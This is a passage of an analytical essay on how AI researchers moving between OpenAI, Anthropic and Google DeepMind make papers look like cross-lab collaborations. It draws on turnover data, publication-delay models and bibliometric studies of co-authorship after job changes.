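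Kaplan and McCandlish therefore appear as OpenAI authors in February and Anthropic authors in July, although in both cases they had done the work at OpenAI. This is probably because Anthropic did not announce itself publicly until May 2021, so in February there may have been no company name to print. Papers began printing Anthropic's name that summer, which anyone counting bylines would mistake for the start of cooperation between OpenAI and Anthropic.

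In June 2024 OpenAI published *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, by Gao and colleagues, about a method for finding the concepts a language model uses internally. The byline gives OpenAI as the address for every author, including Jan Leike, who had resigned from OpenAI in May and announced before the end of that month that he was joining Anthropic. If the byline had followed the Codex paper's practice, this would also have been an OpenAI–Anthropic paper. Leike had led the OpenAI team concerned until a few weeks before publication, so it is very likely a carried-over paper. A count of bylines correctly shows no cooperation here because nobody updated his address.

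These three papers came out in the months after an author's departure, and nothing suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated on any of them. Only the Codex paper would enter a dataset of cross-lab papers. The number of carried-over papers in such a dataset therefore depends on which address authors customarily print, as well as on how often they change jobs. If authors generally keep the old address, carried-over papers distort the count little, but if they generally print the new one, the same departures can produce hundreds of false links.

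### Carlini's move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic

Carlini announced in March 2025 that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) is unusually useful because it discusses how DeepMind decided which papers its researchers could publish, which most departing researchers say little about.

He had joined Google Brain in 2018, and the group later merged into DeepMind, so his listed affiliation changed from "Google" in 2021 to "Google DeepMind" in 2025 without a change of job. He writes that getting papers approved became considerably harder over those years. He blames DeepMind's leadership, not his colleagues or immediate managers, and says he could write his papers only through a "willingness to just force my way through", regardless of the rules. He believes that research on security flaws in AI should be open by default, and that papers should be free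 of public-relations gloss and legal hedging.

This is Carlini's side of the dispute. He kept the details of his complaints private, and DeepMind's leaders may well have had reasons that he doesn't give. But if his account is roughly right, a company's name on a paper is weaker evidence than it seems that the company at least tolerated the work. A determined and well-known researcher may get a paper out despite the company's reluctance, in which case the name shows only that the company did not stop him.

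Slow approval could also produce more carried-over papers. Suppose a researcher leaves a company at a random moment, at a constant yearly rate $r$, and each paper takes $d$ years to get from finished research to publication. The chance that the researcher leaves during the wait is

$$1 - e^{-rd}.$$

If researchers leave at a yearly rate of one in five ($r = 0.2$), each has about a 5% chance of leaving during a three-month wait and about an 18% chance during a one-year wait. These rates are only illustrative, but they show that slow paper review can give a company more carried-over papers even if its staff leave no more often.

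Carlini's account also covers the period before a job change when researcher and future employer are already talking, which was missing for Amodei's move in 2016. He spent several months choosing between Anthropic, a new nonprofit and a university post, and well over twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from co-founders to junior researchers. He asked about their views on publishing security research and was assured that he would be able to do his work, though he admits that someone else might not have got the same assurances. Researchers and employers can exchange ideas about research during recruitment, and those conversations don't show up in a paper's byline or the start date on a CV. Nothing here shows that Carlini passed on any of DeepMind's secrets.

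One of Carlini's papers appeared in versions from before and after the announcement. In February 2025, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) listed Carlini at Google DeepMind and the other three authors, Javier Rando, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, at ETH Zurich. The position paper argues that the security of language models is harder to study than that of earlier systems. A version for a 2025 workshop on deep learning security still lists Carlini at "Google Deepmind", with no note about a move.

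Rando and colleagues had occasion to look at the address when they shortened the paper for the workshop, moved the case studies to an appendix and changed the layout, so they may not have simply forgotten to update it. Someone also seems to have retyped the affiliation, since the company's name has lost its second capital letter. It is unclear whether they prepared this version before or after 5 March, when Carlini announced the move. The address was still current if they prepared it before then; otherwise they kept the employer he had when he did the work, which is arguably the better choice. In either case, they finished the argument in February, during his time at Google.

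The paper names only one AI developer, Google, so it is not a cross-lab paper. It would have been one if Carlini had listed both Google and Anthropic as affiliations. If he had listed only Anthropic, the paper would still have named a single developer, but it would have been the wrong one, and a study of ties between companies and universities would have credited Anthropic with Google's link to ETH Zurich.

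### Three competitors in a 2026 conference programme

The programme of the USENIX Security conference for 2026 lists a paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*. Carlini now appears under Anthropic. Milad Nasr and Kai Yuanqing Xiao are under OpenAI, and six of the 14 authors are at Google, counting the various ways in which the programme writes the company's name. The remaining five are at ETH Zurich, Northeastern University, LearnPrompting and a company called AI Sequrity. With OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the three developers, the number of cross-lab pairs is

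$$2 \times 1 + 2 \times 6 + 1 \times 6 = 20.$$

A program that took "Google", "Google DeepMind" and "Google Research, Brain" for three competing companies would find 29.

Nasr also came from Google DeepMind, where *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) lists him beside Carlini. If both are counted at Google, the paper has no Anthropic author and OpenAI has only Xiao, which leaves $1 \times 8 = 8$ pairs, all between Xiao and someone at Google. Unless Xiao also once worked there, the paper would probably still have linked OpenAI with Google if nobody had moved. Its link to Anthropic, which makes it look like a rare case of three rivals working together, depends on Carlini's move alone.

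The partnership also predates these affiliations. The position paper cites an earlier paper by Carlini, Nasr, Tramèr and others, and Tramèr is also on the 2026 byline. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues thanked Tramèr and Andreas Terzis, one of the Google DeepMind authors in 2026, for feedback. Largely the same people kept reading each other's work and writing together while their employers changed.

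The byline doesn't show whether the research began before the moves. Carlini's announcement came more than a year before the 2026 conference, so the whole project could have taken place after he left Google. If so, he and Nasr were at two different companies, working with former colleagues at a third, and knowledge could pass among all three. If they started earlier, they carried part of the work over to their new jobs. In either case, the programme contains no sign of an agreement between the employers. It also doesn't establish where Carlini works now. He planned to stay at Anthropic for a year and then reconsider, so the affiliation listed in the programme may be out of date.

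The next table compares the number of pairs on each byline with the number that would remain if authors who had moved from one developer to another were counted under the earlier one.

| Paper | Pairs on the byline | Pairs with movers put back | Most likely history |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Activation Atlas*, 2019 | 6 | 0 | Former colleagues, with both employers' support |
| Hernandez and colleagues, 2021 | 0 | 0 | Carried over, old address kept |
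| Chen and colleagues, 2021 | 212 | 0 | Carried over, new address printed |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | 1 | 1 | New work by individuals |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | 0 | 0 | Carried over, old address kept |
| Rando and colleagues, 2025 | 0 | 0 | Finished before the move was announced |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2026 | 20 | 8 | Former colleagues and others; start of work unknown |

The Codex paper and "Activation Atlas" both drop to zero when people are counted at their old employers. Zero is correct for the Codex paper, but it misses the cooperation on "Activation Atlas" that Google and OpenAI both announced. The calculation measures how much a byline depends on job changes, and an analyst needs other evidence to find out whether the employers were involved.

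### Cooperation that the employers arranged

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) is a useful contrast because OpenAI and DeepMind cooperated on it well before a job change connected its authors. Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed how to train an AI system by asking people which of two short clips of its behaviour they preferred. Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI, while Leike and Shane Legg were at DeepMind. Each company announced the work as a collaboration between their safety teams.

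Leike later joined OpenAI. Chen and colleagues list him there in July 2021, four years after the paper, so his move can't have led to it. An analyst who checked only whether two authors had ever shared an employer, and not when, would wrongly class Christiano and Leike with Olah and his old colleagues.

Amodei is a subtler case because he had come from Google, DeepMind's owner, the year before. A one-year look-back that treats Google and DeepMind as a single employer would count him as a former colleague of Legg's, although they had worked in separately run laboratories. The paper is strong evidence of arranged cooperation, and is about as free of the effects of job changes as can be expected in such a small field.

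Some of the strongest cooperation between laboratories produces no co-authored paper. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and each relaxed some of its safeguards to allow the other's tests. Each company published its own report in August, so a count of co-authored papers would miss this work. The companies had to agree on access and publication, which is more than "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" required from its authors' employers. Each company also learned how its models performed on tests designed by a competitor.

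In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the two companies announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first, and both brought forward their own switch to newer encryption standards to the first half of 2027. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat…* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

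The two companies made the discoveries separately and cooperated in disclosing them. They name no algorithms in their joint statement and are withholding their methods, so there is no research paper to count yet. If each company eventually publishes its own paper, listing only its own staff as authors, a search for cross-lab papers will still find no link between them.

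## Employment records: how often AI researchers change companies

How often job changes add a second company to a paper's byline depends largely on how many researchers leave each laboratory in a year and how many of them join a competitor. No public register records either number, so analysts estimate both from self-written profiles on sites such as LinkedIn. Most of the recent figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

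### AI job changes from 2010 to 2022

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces AI workers' moves between companies from 2010 to 2022, using about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. The records came from Revelio Labs, a firm that licenses workforce data. A job counted as AI work if its title or description contained at least one of 213 terms. The researchers recorded a move when a person's consecutive jobs were at different companies, and dated it by the year the new job started. They counted it as an AI move if the job the person left was AI work.

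AI hiring became more concentrated. The tenth of companies that hired the most AI workers made 55.8% of all AI hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. Outside AI, the share stayed near 83%. If researchers increasingly work for the same few employers, a carried-over paper is more likely to link two well-known ones. But the trend is only loose evidence about AI laboratories, because a tenth is still a lot of companies (the US network contained 2,255 firms in 2022) and the ten most central firms included JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors.

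Li and colleagues also report yearly "core retention", the share of core companies that are still in the core a year later. It averages 72.6% for AI in the United States, against 90.5% for other work. The core is the tenth of companies with the highest PageRank, a score that is high for companies that hire from other high-scoring companies. Core retention doesn't measure how many employees stay in their jobs, since a company could keep all its staff and still drop out of the core.

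The study also leaves out most of the moves that matter for cross-lab papers. It covers only publicly traded companies, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, so Amodei's move from Google to OpenAI in 2016 would not appear. It treats subsidiaries as part of their parent company, so it does not count moves between DeepMind and the rest of Google. It includes only moves between companies with headquarters in the same market (the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia), and it stops at 2022 because records of later moves are less complete.

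In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) built a different network from Revelio's data by changing how links are dated. They identified some 1.2 million AI workers in about 460 million US job records, and linked two companies if one had hired at least one AI worker from the other in the past five years. Li and colleagues would record a single hire in 2018 as one move in that year, whereas Wang and colleagues would link the two companies for five years, and the link would be no stronger if a hundred people had moved.

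### Leaving rates at the leading laboratories

For the laboratories themselves, SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, calculated how many employees were still at each company two years after joining. These were people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If a share $R$ remains after two years and people leave at a constant yearly rate $h$, then

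$$R = e^{-2h}, \qquad h = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln R.$$

The next table gives SignalFire's retention figures and the leaving rates they imply. The last column comes from a newer source, Zeki Data.

| Company | Still employed after two years | Implied yearly leaving rate | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
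| OpenAI | 67% | 20% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 22% | 3 (2025) |

SignalFire's figures cover all employees, not just researchers, and the figure for Meta covers the whole company because its AI group has no separate LinkedIn page. SignalFire also uses the database behind the report to help its portfolio companies recruit, so the report also advertises the database.

Zeki Data is a British company that tracks AI talent, so it too gains from publicity about researchers changing jobs. It gave its figures to Fortune magazine, which published them in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Zeki followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, using public information compiled in August 2026. It left out managers, executives and interns, so its sample is closer to the people who write papers, though it would miss an intern like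 Christiano in 2016.

Hires per departure is not a leaving rate, because a company that is growing fast will have a high ratio even if many people leave. With steady growth, the two are related by

$$h = \frac{\ln(1+g)}{k-1},$$

where $g$ is yearly growth in staff and $k$ is hires per departure. Zeki put yearly growth in research and engineering staff at roughly 97% for OpenAI and 152% for Anthropic, which gives leaving rates of about 14% and 4%. These are lower than the rates from SignalFire's data, but the growth figures are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025 alone, so the comparison is rough.

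Zeki found that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors had left DeepMind. The paper, on predicting the shapes of proteins, came out in July 2021, so they left at a rate of about 12% a year, the same rate implied by SignalFire's figure for DeepMind.

Biographies of founders suggest much faster turnover, but they are a biased sample because everyone who founded a competitor had left their previous employer. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab's founders stayed at OpenAI for about three to four years on average. If that were typical, 25–33% of staff would leave each year, but the average excludes colleagues who are still at OpenAI.

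### Where the leavers go

A departure makes a paper look like cooperation between competitors only if the author joins another AI developer. Zeki found that Anthropic had hired 25% of the people who left DeepMind over the previous year, Meta 21% and OpenAI 14%, which adds up to 60%. Nolan doesn't say whether these percentages are based on everyone who left or only on those whose next job was known. If they exclude people whose next job was unknown, the true share is lower. There are no equivalent figures for people leaving the other three companies.

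SignalFire found in 2025 that about eight engineers left OpenAI for Anthropic for every one who moved the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to one, also in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic's size probably explains some of this imbalance, since a small, growing company hires many people and has few to lose. Some more recent moves have been away from Anthropic. TMTPost (钛媒体), in *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*, reported on 5 November 2026 that Cat Wu, the head of product for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had joined OpenAI.

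Some researchers also return to a former employer. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes Lilian Weng leaving Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, and cites a report that she was rejoining OpenAI. If a profile later lists only the two stays at OpenAI, or merges them into one, it will be hard to tell which laboratory a paper from the period in between came from.

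### Months with no clear employer

Google lost two of its best-known researchers in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini work, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) put both departures in the same week. News reports can misdate even prominent moves like these. On 3 August, Axios wrote that they had happened "last month", which would be July.

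A departure can also have several correct dates. *The AI talent war just escalated* (Lacsina, 2026) reported on 20 June that Jumper was leaving DeepMind after nearly nine years and planned a short break before starting at Anthropic. The move had an announcement date, a last day at DeepMind and a first day at Anthropic. A paper published during the break would have had no current employer to list for Jumper. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported that OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that a senior safety and policy executive would leave on 24 July.

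According to Sina (新浪网), in *Claude Code 大牛 Thariq 跳槽 OpenAI* (2026), Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, announced leaving Anthropic on 24 October and joining OpenAI about a month later, on 26 November. Phoenix (凤凰网), in *华人研究员接连离职、GPT-6.2口碑失守* (2026), wrote that news of the physicist Xi Yin joining OpenAI emerged in late May and that Yin announced leaving on 3 November. A dataset that records each person's employer every January would miss Yin's entire time at OpenAI.

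Contracts can make these gaps much longer. A non-compete clause forbids an employee to work for a competitor for a period after leaving. DeepMind used such clauses for some staff, particularly on projects such as Gemini, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). The company may keep paying the employee not to work during this period, which is known as garden leave. Al-Sibai, in *Google Is Allegedly Paying Top AI Researchers to Just Sit Around*, relayed a report that some DeepMind staff in the United Kingdom had six months of garden leave, and a smaller number had up to a year. Google defended its terms as standard. California law voids most non-compete clauses, so staff there can usually join a competitor straight away.

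Someone on garden leave is still on DeepMind's payroll but does no research there, and may already have accepted a job elsewhere. Their profile could reasonably list DeepMind, the next employer or no employer. Li and colleagues dated each move by the start year of the new job, which puts it at the end of the gap. If departures are spread evenly over the year, a six-month gap shifts half of the moves into the next calendar year, and a one-month gap shifts about one in twelve.

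### How many papers could be affected

The earlier formula for one author leaving while a paper waits for publication extends easily to several. Suppose each author leaves at a yearly rate $h$ and the paper appears $L$ years after the work. The chance that one author is still there is $e^{-hL}$. If people leave independently of one another, the chance that all $n$ authors are still there is that number multiplied by itself $n$ times, or $e^{-nhL}$. The chance that at least one has left is therefore

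$$1 - e^{-nhL}.$$

With six authors, a leaving rate of 15% and a nine-month wait ($n = 6$, $h = 0.15$, $L = 0.75$), this is about 49%. If a share $q$ of leavers join a rival laboratory, the chance that at least one author has done so is

$$1 - e^{-nqhL}.$$

If three in ten leavers do ($q = 0.3$), an analyst who used each author's employer on the day of publication would count about 18% of papers written entirely at one laboratory as cross-lab papers.

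These inputs are illustrative. The leaving rate is within the range that SignalFire's figures imply, but the other values are plausible guesses. In the next table, one input changes at a time.

| Case | At least one author has left | At least one has joined a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Six authors, 15% leaving rate, nine months, three in ten to rivals | 49% | 18% |
| Three authors | 29% | 10% |
| Fourteen authors | 79% | 38% |
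| 11% leaving rate | 39% | 14% |
| 22% leaving rate | 63% | 26% |
| Five-week wait ($L = 0.1$) | 9% | 3% |
| Fifteen-month wait ($L = 1.25$) | 68% | 29% |
| Six in ten to rivals | 49% | 33% |

The wait before publication matters more than the differences in leaving rates between laboratories. Authors who post a preprint within weeks have little time to change jobs, but a conference may publish the same paper most of a year later. Company policy can lengthen the wait. Nolan cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some commercially sensitive papers about generative AI. Adding six months to a nine-month wait would raise the share of papers affected by a job change from 18% to 29%.

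Garden leave, by contrast, would lower the share. If every leaver had to wait six months before joining a rival, only those who left in the first three of the nine months before publication could have a new employer by then, and the share would fall from 18% to about 7%. If a laboratory imposed both the embargo and the leave, the share would return to 18%, because the two delays cancel out. DeepMind applied each policy only to some papers or some staff, so its actual figure could be anywhere in between, or outside that range if its other inputs differ.

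Far fewer papers will list two companies than the formula suggests, because some authors keep their old address. Even if only a small share of movers list their new employer, the effect could matter because genuine cooperation is rare. Suppose the laboratories publish 1,000 papers with six authors each, of which 20 are real joint projects and 980 each come from a single laboratory. If every mover listed the new employer, about 180 of the 980 would name a rival, and nine in ten apparent cross-lab papers would result from job changes. If only one mover in ten did so, job changes would produce about 20 such papers, roughly as many as the real joint projects.

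### When colleagues leave together

The formula depends on people leaving independently, but colleagues often don't. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Luke Metz, Sam Schoenholz and Barret Zoph, all from the founding team of Thinking Machines Lab, were returning to OpenAI together. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed Jumper to Anthropic soon after he left. Co-authors are especially likely to move together because they share managers, interests and friends.

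When co-authors leave in groups, fewer papers lose an author, but those papers lose more of them. Suppose the six authors are three pairs, and each pair always leaves together. The chance that at least one author has left then falls from 49% to 29%, because there are only three independent decisions to leave. If all six always leave together, the chance is 11%. The average number of departures per paper is about 0.64 in all three cases.

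If one member of a six-person team moves to another company before their paper is published, the paper adds five cross-lab pairs to a count of collaborations between the two companies. If two members move there together, it adds eight, so the companies appear to collaborate more closely even though the only difference is that one more person changed jobs. If all six join the same rival, the paper adds no cross-lab pairs, and an analyst who uses their employers at publication will credit the whole paper to a company that had no part in the work.

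Differences between teams also lower the share of papers that have lost an author. If half the papers come from settled teams with a leaving rate of 5%, and half from unsettled teams with a rate of 25%, the average rate is still 15%. But about 44% of papers have lost an author, rather than 49%, because several departures from one unsettled team may affect only one paper. The false links would then cluster in a few teams and a few months, which could easily look like a burst of cooperation between two companies.

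## Bibliometric studies of what happens to co-authorship after a move

Leaving rates give a rough idea of how often an author changes jobs while a paper waits for publication. Bibliometricians have studied two things these rates don't measure: how often former colleagues keep writing together after one of them moves, and how often people join a laboratory because they have already written with someone there. Most of this work covers university researchers.

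### How many co-authors a mover keeps

In *Dynamics of scientific collaboration networks due to academic migrations*, Paraskevopoulos, Boldrini and colleagues (2021) used Scopus, a database of scientific publications, to follow 84,141 researchers who had changed institution at least once. For each move, they compared the researcher's co-authors at the old institution with those at the new one. On average, 27.9% of the old co-authors, or about two people, wrote with the researcher again after the move.

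The result depends on whether the researcher's circle of co-authors grew or shrank:

| | All moves | Circle grew | Circle shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of moves | 218,077 | 121,980 | 81,027 |
| Old co-authors who appear again | 27.9% | 36.4% | 14.3% |
| Share of the new circle who are old co-authors | 22.3% | 11.8% | 36.1% |

The circle of co-authors stayed the same size after the other 15,070 moves. The 36.4% would overstate how many ties survive a typical move, since it covers only researchers whose circle grew. Career stage made less difference. Researchers three to six years into their careers kept 32% of their co-authors, compared with 25% for those more than 38 years in.

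The bottom row is closer to what an analyst of cross-lab papers needs. After a move, roughly one in five of a researcher's co-authors is someone they had also written with before it. But this is a share of people, and the share of papers could be quite different if a researcher writes often with one earlier co-author and only once with everyone else.

In these percentages, the old circle includes everyone the researcher wrote with while at the old institution, not only colleagues there. Some of these co-authors worked at third institutions, and some may already have been at the new one. If a researcher at Lab A writes with someone at Lab B and then joins Lab B, that co-author counts as kept, although their next paper together will name only one laboratory.

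Petersen (2018), in *Multiscale impact of researcher mobility*, studied 26,170 physicists over the ten years centred on each move to another country, and matched the movers with similar physicists who had stayed. In 11% of the moves, the physicist stopped all collaboration with the country they had left. *The academic wanderer* (2021), a later study of co-author networks, cites the 11% as the share of moves that ended all former collaborations. That is a stronger claim, because a physicist who leaves France and drops every French co-author may still write with an earlier co-author in Japan.

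Paraskevopoulos and colleagues found complete breaks more often than Petersen did. After 67,602 moves, or 31% of the total, none of the old co-authors appeared again. This count excludes complete breaks after which the researcher had the same number of co-authors as before. Part of the difference is probably because Petersen gave each physicist about five years after the move to publish with someone from the old country, whereas a stay in the Scopus study could be as short as six months.

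### Leftover papers and new projects

Neither study can reliably tell a carried-over paper from a new project, because both rely on publication dates. Paraskevopoulos and colleagues date a stay at an institution from the first paper that lists it to the first paper that lists the next one. The researcher may have changed jobs a year before that next paper appeared. If the paper reports work done at the old job, it still marks the start of the "after" period, and the former colleagues on it count as kept co-authors even if they never work with the researcher again.

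Leftover papers that keep the old address cause a different error. Suppose a researcher's first paper from the new institution appears in January, a leftover with the old address in February, and another paper from the new institution in March. A program that infers moves from addresses will record three moves: to the new institution, back to the old one, and to the new one again.

Many of the moves counted from affiliations on papers may not be real job changes. Paraskevopoulos and colleagues first counted 561,389 moves, or 6.7 per researcher, but 343,312 of these came just before or just after a stay of less than six months. They suggest that these short stays appear because some authors have several affiliations and some papers come out late with the address the author had at submission. They removed all of these moves from the main analysis, which left 2.8 per researcher.

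The filter removes the false moves, but in the example above it would also remove the real one, since each of the three moves borders a one-month stay. Researchers who publish leftover work under an old address are therefore especially likely to be missing from the 27.9%. Paraskevopoulos and colleagues report that the filter made little difference, but it matters for some results. The average number of co-authors kept changed only from 1.93 to 2.15, while the median growth in the size of the circle went from 8% to 36%.

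Petersen's matching of movers with physicists who stayed can separate the effect of moving from any general rise in collaboration abroad, since that rise would appear in both groups. But it doesn't show how many leftover papers the movers had, because physicists who stayed have none from a job change. One leftover paper with an old colleague would be enough to keep a move out of the 11%, so the share of moves after which physicists began nothing new with the source country is probably higher.

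Employment records can date a move independently of the papers. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) uses yearly snapshots of where professors worked, and counts a move when none of a professor's employers in one year appear in the next. It found 12,207 moves by 11,535 professors, or about 1.06 each. This is much lower than in the Scopus study, but it doesn't mean that the remaining moves there are mostly false. Professors have more settled jobs than postdocs, and the publications in this study cover only 2011 to 2020. With independent dates, an analyst could look separately at papers from the first year after a move, when most papers left over from before it should appear, and at papers from the fourth or fifth year, when few should.

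A move can also lead to papers between people who have never shared an employer. Ito, Chavarro and colleagues (2024), in *From drains to bridges*, reconstructed the careers and co-authors of 19,158 Colombian scientists from 1990 to 2021. They found that scientists who had stayed in Colombia gained foreign co-authors by writing with someone who had gone abroad for a doctorate. The association was stronger when that person was still abroad than when they had returned. But the new foreign ties tended to be short-lived, and lasted only while the mobile scientist stayed involved.

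The same could happen between laboratories. A researcher who moves from Google to OpenAI may introduce a new colleague to an old one, and the three may write a paper together. A filter for former colleagues would flag only the pairing of the mover and the old colleague, although neither cross-lab pair would exist without the move. A later paper by the two who were introduced, without the mover, would be better evidence of a lasting connection between the laboratories.

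### Moving to where one's co-authors work

Sometimes the joint paper comes before the job change. Campbell, Di Lorenzo and Tartari (2021), in *Employer-Employee Matching and Complementary Assets*, argue that co-authors are useful in hiring. A co-author can tell an employer what a candidate is like to work with and tell the candidate what the employer is like.

One study examined 349 life scientists at British universities between 1995 and 2009, using their CVs to date any moves. Of these scientists, 156 changed university. Sixty-six of the movers, or 42%, went to a university where a co-author from the previous five years worked.

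Having 10% more co-authors at other institutions was associated with a 2.8% higher likelihood of moving to a co-author's university, compared with staying put. This result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but a second model gave a similar figure, 2.5%, that passed it. The absolute effect is small in both models. Only about 1.6% of the scientists moved to a co-author's university in a given year, so a 2.5% increase adds 0.04 percentage points.

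The 42% is hard to interpret without knowing how many universities each scientist had co-authors at. Someone with co-authors at half of all British universities who picked a new university at random would have a 50% chance of joining one where they had a co-author. Having more outside co-authors would also make such a move more likely by chance, so the same problem affects the 2.8%.

Rottenkolber, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The role of professional networks and institutional prestige*, deal with this by comparing the institution each researcher chose with others that the researcher might have chosen. They studied the first career moves of about 172,000 researchers between 1996 and 2020. Besides direct co-authors, they counted co-authors of co-authors, and they measured the strength of researcher $i$'s personal tie to institution $j$ as a share:

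$$s_{ij} = \frac{\text{people in } i\text{'s network who work at } j}{\text{everyone in } i\text{'s network}}.$$

They also measured how much each pair of institutions published together. The researchers then estimated the probability that $i$ chose $j$ from a set $C_i$ of 50 institutions:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\beta^\top x_{ij} - \log q_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in C_i} \exp(\beta^\top x_{ik} - \log q_{ik})}.$$

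Here $x_{ij}$ contains the strength of both kinds of tie and other facts, such as the institutions' rankings, and $\beta$ contains the weights the model estimates for them. The term $q_{ij}$ corrects for how they sampled the 50 institutions, because they deliberately included more with existing ties than a random draw would.

*Supporting Information for The Role of Professional Networks and Institutional Prestige* reports a weight of 0.728 for the strength of personal ties and 0.480 for ties between institutions. Both were associated with a higher chance that a researcher would choose an institution, personal ties more strongly. These weights don't translate into simple percentages because the model lets the effect of a tie vary with the rankings of the old and new institutions. If a researcher had only one kind of tie to an institution, the chance of going there rose noticeably only when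 that tie was among the strongest fifth.

Overall, 47.2% of the researchers moved to an institution where they had a personal tie. But the average researcher had about 15 direct co-authors and 726 people in the wider network, too many to know well. Only 19.1% joined an institution where a direct co-author worked, about half of Campbell and colleagues' 42%, perhaps because people making their first move have had less time to find co-authors elsewhere. (A second table in the supplement gives 45.0% instead of 47.2%, and 22.0% instead of 19.1%.)

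Rottenkolber and colleagues describe their results as associations, since talent or other unmeasured factors may affect both a researcher's network and the choice of employer. They had no data on vacancies, so the 50 institutions are guesses at where jobs were available. The analysis covers only people who moved, so it can't show whether having co-authors elsewhere makes a researcher more likely to leave.

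Publication dates may cause errors here too. For each year, Rottenkolber and colleagues took the address that appeared most often on a researcher's papers, and recorded a move when it changed. Suppose a researcher starts a new job in January 2014. That year they publish two papers from their previous job with the old address, and one paper with new colleagues. The old address is the most frequent for 2014, so the move is recorded in 2015. The new colleagues then look like co-authors from before the move, and the researcher seems to have followed them to the new institution. Campbell and colleagues mostly avoid this error because CVs list job dates separately from publication dates.

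### When the paper comes before the shared employer

A rule that excludes every cross-lab paper whose authors have ever worked for the same company would also exclude real work between laboratories whenever one author later joined the other's company. In Campbell and colleagues' sample, 66 of 349 scientists (19%) moved to a co-author's university within 15 years. The same rule applied to universities would exclude most of their earlier papers with that co-author, even though the two worked at different universities when they wrote them.

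Such a filter would also remove the 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind, because Leike later joined OpenAI. It should therefore count only employers that two authors shared before they did the work.

Such a paper may still be connected to a job change. Writing it may have made the authors interested in working together permanently, or one laboratory may already have been trying to hire the other's researcher. Either way, people at the two laboratories did the research together, and each probably learned something from the other. But if hiring was the purpose, the paper is poor evidence that the employers wanted to cooperate, since one of them was about to lose a researcher to the other.

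Once a researcher has moved to a co-author's laboratory, the pair's papers name only that laboratory. Campbell and colleagues found that scientists who joined a co-author had an extra gain in output of about 35% of their earlier output, partly from work with new colleagues. A count of joint papers between the two universities could therefore fall just as the two authors began to work more closely. Carter's move from Google to OpenAI had this effect.

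Carter's case also shows why 42% and 19% are too high as estimates of how often a joint paper between strangers leads to a job. Carter had co-authors at another company, Olah and Schubert, only because they had left Google first. Campbell and colleagues would count a similar move between universities as a move to a co-author, although it reunites former colleagues. To distinguish such reunions from moves that followed a paper between strangers, an analyst would need to know where both people had worked before their first joint paper.

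### Emigrants and second addresses in Russian science

Researchers who study international collaboration face the same choice about which papers to remove. Gök and Karaulova started from 39,448 English-language papers published in 2015 with at least one address in Russia. About 37% also had an address abroad, and these are the 14,476 international papers described earlier. Gök and Karaulova sorted these international papers by the authors' locations and by whether their names were Russian.

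| Authors of the international papers | Share |
|---|---|
| Researchers in Russia, with foreign researchers who have no Russian heritage | 31.1% |
| Researchers in Russia, with people of Russian heritage abroad and other foreign researchers | 31% |
| Researchers in Russia, with only people of Russian heritage abroad | 15.9% |
| International only because an author lists addresses in Russia and abroad | 21% |

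Gök and Karaulova conclude that about 68% of the papers have an author from the Russian diaspora, meaning a person of Russian heritage who works abroad. They get this figure by adding the last three rows. But the bottom row can also include people with no Russian heritage who have a second post in Russia, so the 47% in the two middle rows is the firmer figure.

The researchers suspect that many of the second addresses are "residual". Scientists who listed two addresses tended to acknowledge foreign funding and to work at prominent American universities, so the foreign job was probably their main one. An emigrant might keep a Russian affiliation to stay in touch with a former institution, and the institution might offer one because it gets credit for the papers. If so, many of these papers reflect an earlier move, much like a paper on which an AI researcher lists both the old employer and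 the new one.

A Russian name is a weaker sign of an earlier move, because it doesn't show where someone has worked. Of the names Gök and Karaulova's method identifies as Russian, 98% are correct, but they warn that names in other post-Soviet countries can look similar. Papers in the 15.9% row are especially likely to have an author in one of those countries, so some of these supposed emigrants may never have lived in Russia.

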